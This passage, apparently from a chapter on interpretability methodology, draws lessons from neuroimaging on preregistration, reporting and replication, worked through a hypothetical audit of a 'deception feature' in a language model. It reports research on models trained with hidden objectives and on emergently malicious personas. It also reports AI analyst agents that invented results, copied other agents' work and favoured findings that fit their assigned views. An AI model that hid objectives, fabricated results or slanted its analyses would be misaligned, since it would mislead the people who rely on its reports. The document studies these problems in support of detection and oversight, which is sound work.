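$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch has changed $w$ from 0 to 1, so the output changes. It has used the difference in $u$ to switch on a pathway that stays off in normal use. The researcher sees that the direction separates deceptive from honest passages and changes what the model does, and wrongly concludes that the model uses it to deceive. Méloux and colleagues relate this problem to backup pathways, since in both cases the network has more than one route to the same output.

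Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 models, both in the Mary and John task and in factual recall. One check is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers respond to. In the example, that part is $w$, which is 0 on both kinds of passage, so patching it changes nothing.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues showed that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the check can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated the directions. They still credited Makelov and colleagues' paper with moving the field forward.

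A small change to the example shows why the two sides can disagree. Let $w$ be 0.5 on deceptive passages and −0.5 on honest ones, so that it carries information the model uses. Patching along the diagonal now moves $w$ from −0.5 to 1, while patching $w$ alone moves it only to 0.5. The diagonal patch exaggerates a real effect, and whether that counts as an illusion depends partly on how the term is defined. Readers would learn more from the results of both patches than from the label.

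### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even exact interventions can lead to a poor explanation. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 microprocessor used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated the chip running three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

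"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each of a simulated chip's roughly 3,500 transistors in turn and checked which video games still started. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though the chip has no part devoted to that game. Its transistors make up general circuits that add or store numbers, and the games happen to need different ones. By the logic of many lesion studies, the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong would be mislabeled "Donkey Kong transistors". Other standard neuroscience methods, such as looking for transistors whose activity matched the brightness of the screen, also failed to reveal how the chip works.

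The experiment tested only three games, which limits its value as a model of interpretability. With hundreds of short programs, a researcher could have noticed that a transistor matters whenever the chip adds. Tests on this scale are easy to run on a language model. If deleting the deception feature reduces lying, the auditor should also test whether deleting it affects fiction, negotiation, jokes and polite refusals. A feature that matters for all of them may help the model keep track of what a listener believes, which lying also requires.

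### Tests of usefulness

A label is also more credible if it helps someone do a task better than they could without it. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets by comparing probes trained on SAE features with simple methods such as logistic regression on the raw activations. Some tests used few training examples, mislabeled examples, or test data that differed from the training data.

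SAE probes did best on some datasets, but this could have been chance. The researchers therefore simulated choosing the best method for each dataset on validation data and then scoring it on test data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not consistently improve the test scores. SAEs also exposed faults in some datasets, but simple baselines could expose the same faults. On AxBench, a benchmark published the same year, prompting a model steered it better than any method that changes its activations, and SAEs did poorly at both steering and detecting concepts.

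Other results from 2025 are more favourable. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas that were active before the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is stronger evidence for the label than a deletion would be, because damage could cause many different wrong answers, and the model gave the specific one expected if the label was right. The researchers said that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

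Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They found an SAE feature for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. Its activity also helped predict which models would misbehave.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind test closer to the auditor's job. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs among other methods. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the three teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. In 2026 work by Shone and Dunlap, single neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, which suggests that the dictionary may not be essential.

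These results conflict less than they seem to. Kantamneni and colleagues gave every method labelled examples of the concept, which can be used to fit a probe directly. The teams looking for a hidden objective had no such examples because they didn't know what the objective was. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. The auditor already knows the concept of interest, so a probe is probably the better alarm, and the SAE may be more useful for finding what causes the probe's false alarms.

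### Passages that separate the labels

Whichever alarm the auditor chooses, its label is a hypothesis about what triggers it. The auditor can test that hypothesis by writing passages that should trigger the alarm if the label is right but not if a rival label is.

| What the model writes | "Deliberate deception" | "Text about lying" | "False statement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest summary of a crime novel | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
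| A sales report with a figure the model knows is wrong | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| A wrong date that the model learned as correct | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

It is hard to establish what information the model has. For the sales report, the auditor could ask the model for the same figure in a neutral setting and keep only the cases where it answers correctly.

The labels also imply different effects from strengthening the direction. If the direction represents deliberate deception, the model should misreport figures that it would otherwise report correctly. If it represents text about lying, the model should start writing about liars but still report the figures correctly.

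## Preregistration, shared pipelines and replication

Even when an auditor runs all of these tests carefully, readers may not be able to judge the result, because they can't see how many features, thresholds and passages the auditor tried first. Neuroimagers have spent the past decade trying to solve the same problem with common rules and shared tools.

In *Scanning the horizon*, Poldrack, Baker and colleagues (2017) calculated that the median fMRI study of 2015 could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.75 standard deviations. In high-quality scans of people doing a gambling task, just 10% of the voxels in the relevant regions had effects above 0.5 standard deviations. The team recommended that researchers calculate the sample size they need, pool data in large consortia as geneticists had done, register analysis plans in advance, and label all other analyses as exploratory.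 They opposed requiring a single set of methods, because different studies benefit from different ones.

### Plans registered in advance

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Under either system, the analyst in the amygdala example would have had to choose a rule for head movement before seeing the plot.

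A vague preregistration does little to limit the analyst's choices. *Survey on Open Science Practices in Functional Neuroimaging* (Paret, Unverhau and colleagues, 2021) describes how a clinical trial can register the aim of finding a higher signal in some region for condition A than for condition B. The analyst can still search the whole brain or a small part of it, and can define the region by anatomy or by activity. *A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* covers 62 studies in which patients learned to control their own brain activity. Ten were preregistered, none with a detailed statistical plan.

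Of the 283 fMRI researchers who answered Paret and colleagues' survey, 42% had never preregistered a study and only 14% had ever submitted a registered report. Almost two thirds agreed that their analyses were too complex to preregister, and 53% agreed that preregistering brought too little reward. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most, so real uptake may be lower.

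Researchers also depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 psychology studies that had earned a journal's preregistration badge. Two had followed their plans exactly, and nine disclosed none of their deviations.

The evidence on whether preregistration improves results comes mostly from psychology, and it is mixed. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. Some of that gap may be because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. In 2024 Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results just as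 often and their effects were no smaller. The journal's promise to publish may therefore matter more than the preregistered plan.

In interpretability, preregistration works well for testing a specific claim, such as "this detector will catch most deceptive passages in new scenarios", but poorly for the search that produces the detector. For example, nobody could have predicted that a neuron for the letters "iy" would come to detect "do it yourself". A researcher who finds something like that can only label it exploratory and test it on new data.

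A preregistered plan is also weaker evidence in interpretability than in a new fMRI study. The fMRI scans don't exist when the plan is registered, but an open model's weights are already available, so someone could run the analysis, see that it works, and register it the next day.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) raises a similar concern about studies of AI agents' behaviour, where another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tried 2,430 ways of testing whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates towards it. Depending on the settings, the effect was strong, absent or reversed. Vaccaro's preregistration template therefore requires researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

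That disclosure relies on honesty. A firmer safeguard is to make the plan depend on something that doesn't exist yet, such as test passages that a colleague will write after the auditor registers the plan. This requires little beyond the colleague's time. Registered reports would be harder to introduce, because most machine-learning papers go to conferences that review finished work, and a model may be out of date before a journal reviews the plan.

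### Reporting standards

In 2016 a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping published a reporting standard, the *OHBM COBIDAS Report*. It contains checklists for each stage of a study, from design to data sharing. According to the neuroinformatics organisation INCF, the checklists have more than 100 items.

*The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* applied a checklist based on earlier guidelines to 100 papers from 2010 and 2011. The median paper reported 51% of the items, and none of the papers gave the size of a nonsignificant effect.

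It is harder to show that COBIDAS helped. *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* cites a review of 160 fMRI papers, most of which followed several COBIDAS recommendations, such as clearly describing the study's design (85%) and the correction for head movement (77%). But about three quarters of the papers appeared before 2016, so COBIDAS can't explain these figures.

Later papers still omitted many details. *A Window Into the State of the Science* examined 919 MRI and fMRI studies from 2019 and found that only 31% gave reasons for missing scans. Papers with larger samples received more citations, but papers with fuller reporting did not, so researchers had little incentive to report more.

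Poor reporting also makes it harder to learn from past studies. *Do You Match What I Match?* reviews more than 20 years of work with the face-matching task that researchers use to measure amygdala responses. The reviewers planned to score how well each paper followed the guidelines, but gave up because the reporting was too inconsistent.

Researchers could easily follow a checklist for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It would include the layer, seed, dictionary size, sparsity setting, training text, labelling model and alarm threshold, most of which researchers already disclose when they publish their code. The most useful item would be the number of features, layers and settings they searched, because published code seldom includes abandoned attempts. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report routinely how much a circuit changes when they resample the prompts, which takes computing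 time but no new data.

The main obstacle is that interpretability has no body like the Organization for Human Brain Mapping to agree on a list. Journals and conferences could require a list anyway.

### Shared formats and pipelines

Also in 2016, Krzysztof Gorgolewski and colleagues introduced the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a set of rules for naming scan files, arranging them in folders and recording how the scanner made them. Software can then read any BIDS dataset without someone adapting the code to its layout. One such program, fMRIPrep, corrects for head movement and aligns each brain to a standard template. *NeuroAgent* (2026) credits these tools with substantially reducing the number of settings that researchers choose by hand.

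Researchers who use standard preprocessing still have to choose how to analyse the data afterwards. In the 70-team study, teams' answers did not depend significantly on whether they used the scans that the organisers had preprocessed with fMRIPrep.

Interpretability researchers already share more than neuroimagers did at a comparable stage. Anyone can download an open model, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope offers more than 400 trained SAEs. Sharing a dictionary saves a lot of computing, but everyone who uses it also inherits the quirks of its training run. If ten papers study the same Gemma Scope feature, their agreement doesn't show that the feature would reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed. Public collections would be more useful for testing reliability if they included several seeds for at least some settings. Training five seeds would take the developer five times as much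 computing for those settings, but later users wouldn't have to repeat the work.

### Open data and closed weights

Neuroimagers have pooled scans in collections such as the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project and the ENIGMA consortium. In the samples that Poldrack and colleagues examined, the number of studies with more than 100 people rose from 8 in 2012 to 17 in 2015. So far, the clearest benefit of big collections has been to expose weak findings. Marek and colleagues needed them to show that reliably detecting links between brain and behaviour takes thousands of people.

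Two thirds of the researchers in Paret and colleagues' survey had shared raw scans outside their department. Among those who thought the law might prevent sharing, the most common reason was that they couldn't guarantee the volunteers' anonymity. Model weights don't raise this problem, but companies keep their best models closed for commercial and security reasons.

A sceptic can repeat an analysis in an afternoon if the model's weights are open. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations. They can try the same method on an open model, but that tests the method rather than the claim about the closed model.

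A company could still let outsiders test such a claim without giving them the weights. The outsiders would write the plan and keep the test passages secret until the company had committed to a feature and threshold. The company would then run the test and publish the result. It would have to agree in advance to publish even a failure, which may be the hardest part. Preregistration is more valuable here than for open models because readers have no other way to check the claim.

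### Benchmarks and replications

Benchmarks make it harder to demonstrate a method only on favourable examples. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues released more than 200 SAEs for comparison and SAEBench, which scores SAEs on eight measures. Gains on the usual training measures did not reliably lead to gains on more practical ones. The same year, Aaron Mueller and colleagues released MIB, which has one set of tests for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information. On the second set, SAE features did no better than neurons, and a method trained on labelled examples did best.

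A benchmark ranks methods, so the auditor can't learn from it whether a particular deception feature is sound. Researchers can also tune a method to a public benchmark until its score overstates how well it works, as they can with any data they reuse. Organisers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests private.

Replication is better for checking a particular claim. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work, and ARBOR, a project where researchers share partial results and look for collaborators.

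AI agents could take on some of this work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system that judges interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the paper. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 issues that they missed. But rerunning the code with the same seed only checks that the code produces the reported result.

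AI agents have more trouble replicating a study when its description leaves gaps. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes leading agents as good at the engineering in replication but weak at many of the scientific parts.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent has done well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested agents on six published circuit analyses and found that apparent agreement with the human explanations hid deeper problems. For example, an agent may have seen the published answer in its training data, and that answer may be incomplete. An auditor who uses agents to check a feature should therefore include some cases whose answers are known but unpublished, such as a model trained to hide something.

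### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and small extensions that would never make a paper. Much of this is scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find it.

Each claim on the platform would link to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would warn everyone following the claims that depend on it. Over time, users would turn common lessons into guidelines that professional auditors could adopt.

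Lan and colleagues warn that guidelines can create false confidence, so they want them to be minimal, open to revision and only one part of any judgement. One of their example guidelines is to run a method on null baselines. An auditor could follow it by using a completely random network and never test whether the trained embeddings alone explain a feature. A guideline that required researchers to state which rival explanation each control rules out would be harder to satisfy without thinking.

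The platform also needs users, and it had none when the paper appeared. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles that record each person's reviews and replications, but these will help only if employers value them. Collecting replications in one place would be a sensible first step, because it would be useful even if nobody agreed on guidelines.

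### Many analysts at low cost

A study with many human analysts takes years to organise. One finance study with 164 teams took about 27 person-years of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) ran a similar study with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558.

The agents worked alone on ten years of trading data and estimated six trends, such as the change in trading volume. Some measured volume in dollars and found a rise of 6.1% a year, while others counted shares and found a fall of 4.6%. This choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variance in their answers.

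In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, using four models. They gave some agents neutral instructions, told others that the hypothesis was implausible, and encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging instructions. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

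An AI reviewer rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. Excluding them narrowed the gap between the results from different instructions but didn't close it. Anyone who can run 5,000 defensible analyses can publish only the one they like best, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to report the full spread of results and the exact prompts.

An agent's assigned beliefs can also affect its work. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing views on immigration. The agents explored different analyses and tended to report those that fit their views. When two agents found nearly the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare, one treated it as an effect of immigration and the other treated it as a distortion to correct.

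Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses didn't fit the fixed list of categories. A researcher who counts only the choices that fit the list will underestimate how much the analyses differ.

### Whether copies of one model are independent

Agents that run on the same model are more like one analyst repeating the work than a group of analysts. In Gao and Xiao's study, 87% of the agents on Claude Sonnet measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every agent on Claude Opus used another method.

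We can estimate what this does to the number of independent opinions. Suppose each model supplies 75 of the 150 agents. Overall, 43.5% would then choose autocorrelation, and the variance of that choice would be 0.435 × 0.565, or 0.246. The average variance within a model would be only 0.057, so about 77% of the variance would come from the difference between the models. The formula for prompts that share a template applies again, with models in place of templates:

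$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{150}{1 + 74 \times 0.77} \approx 2.6$$

For this choice, 150 agents would be equivalent to fewer than three independent analysts, and adding more copies of the same two models would hardly help. Two models are too few to estimate the 77% figure well, and it will differ for other choices.

Using another developer's model adds some independence. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. But different models can still miss the same things. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the approach that 58% of the human teams chose. The wording of the task may have encouraged this.

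Agents also lose whatever independence they have if they see each other's work. In early trials without strict separation, some found and copied other agents' files. Later, Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Since they switched in both directions, they seem to have been copying rather than deciding which measure was better.

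A reviewer can also share the analysts' blind spots. The reviewer in Bertran and colleagues' study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rejected 18% of the analyses by agents running on the same model, compared with 26–48% for agents running on the other three models. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, but the study can't rule out that the reviewer was biased towards its own model's approach.

For these reasons, Gao and Xiao no longer recommend large crowds of agents. In their later design, one agent lists the possible choices, a second removes the indefensible ones before anyone sees a result, and a program runs the remaining combinations. They applied it to ten published studies at a median cost of $56 each. The share of analyses that supported a paper's main conclusion ranged from zero to more than three quarters.

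The auditor could use the same design for the deception alarm, with one developer's agent listing the choices and another developer's agent removing them. Neither agent should run on the model under audit. The published studies used economic and social data, so agents may not disagree to the same extent about features or circuits.

### A protocol for the deception feature

The auditor first explores 40 scenarios freely, using 30 to choose the feature and 10 to choose the threshold. The auditor then registers the feature, the threshold, the code, the rules in the table, and the number of features and settings tried. A colleague who hasn't seen the feature's top examples writes the 20 test scenarios only after this registration. The test scenarios contain 100 deceptive and 100 honest passages.

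| Test | What the auditor runs | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The alarm on the 20 new scenarios, once | The 95% interval for the share of deceptive passages caught lies above 60% |
| False alarms | The alarm on 100,000 ordinary passages from different documents | At most 60 false alarms |
| Seeds | Ten new SAEs, each with a new seed and new training text | At least nine contain a matching feature whose alarm agrees on 90% of the test passages |
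| Null model | The best of 16,384 random directions, chosen on the same 30 scenarios | The feature catches more, and the interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Intervention | Deleting the feature, and separately an equally active random direction | Deleting the feature reduces false statements by at least 10 points more, without harming other answers |

The earlier target was to fire on no more than 0.08% of honest passages, which is 80 in 100,000. The limit of 60 false alarms is lower to allow for chance.

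The 90% rule for seeds exists because unrelated alarms can agree often. Two alarms that each catch 80% of deceptive passages and fire on 2% of honest ones would agree on about 82% of the test passages even if their errors were independent.

The number of seeds an auditor needs depends on how strong a claim they want to make. If a feature matches in all ten seeds, the 95% lower confidence bound on its match probability is 0.74, as before. For $n$ matches out of $n$ the bound is $0.05^{1/n}$, so it takes 29 seeds to reach 0.90 and 59 to reach 0.95. Ten seeds are enough to screen out a feature that usually disappears, but too few to show that a feature will almost always return.

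For the null model, the auditor sets the random direction's threshold to match the feature's false-alarm rate, so that neither scores better just by firing more often. The auditor computes the intervals by resampling whole scenarios rather than single passages. The auditor would also need the comparison with random layers to claim that the model has learned a concept of deception.

Suppose the alarm flags 78 of the 100 deceptive passages, with an interval of 66% to 90%, and the best random direction flags 61. The interval for the difference excludes zero. Nine of the ten new SAEs contain a matching alarm. Deleting the alarm feature lowers the rate of false statements from 40% to 37%, and deleting the random direction lowers it to 39%. On ordinary text, the alarm gives 240 false positives.

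The feature passes the detection, seed and null-model tests but fails the other two. The auditor therefore has no good evidence that the model uses the feature to deceive, although a backup pathway could be masking its effect. The alarm is also too unreliable for its planned use. If one passage in 1,000 is deceptive, only about a quarter of its warnings will be correct.

It might still help someone decide what to read, but the auditor didn't preregister that use, so the report should label it exploratory and leave it for a new test.
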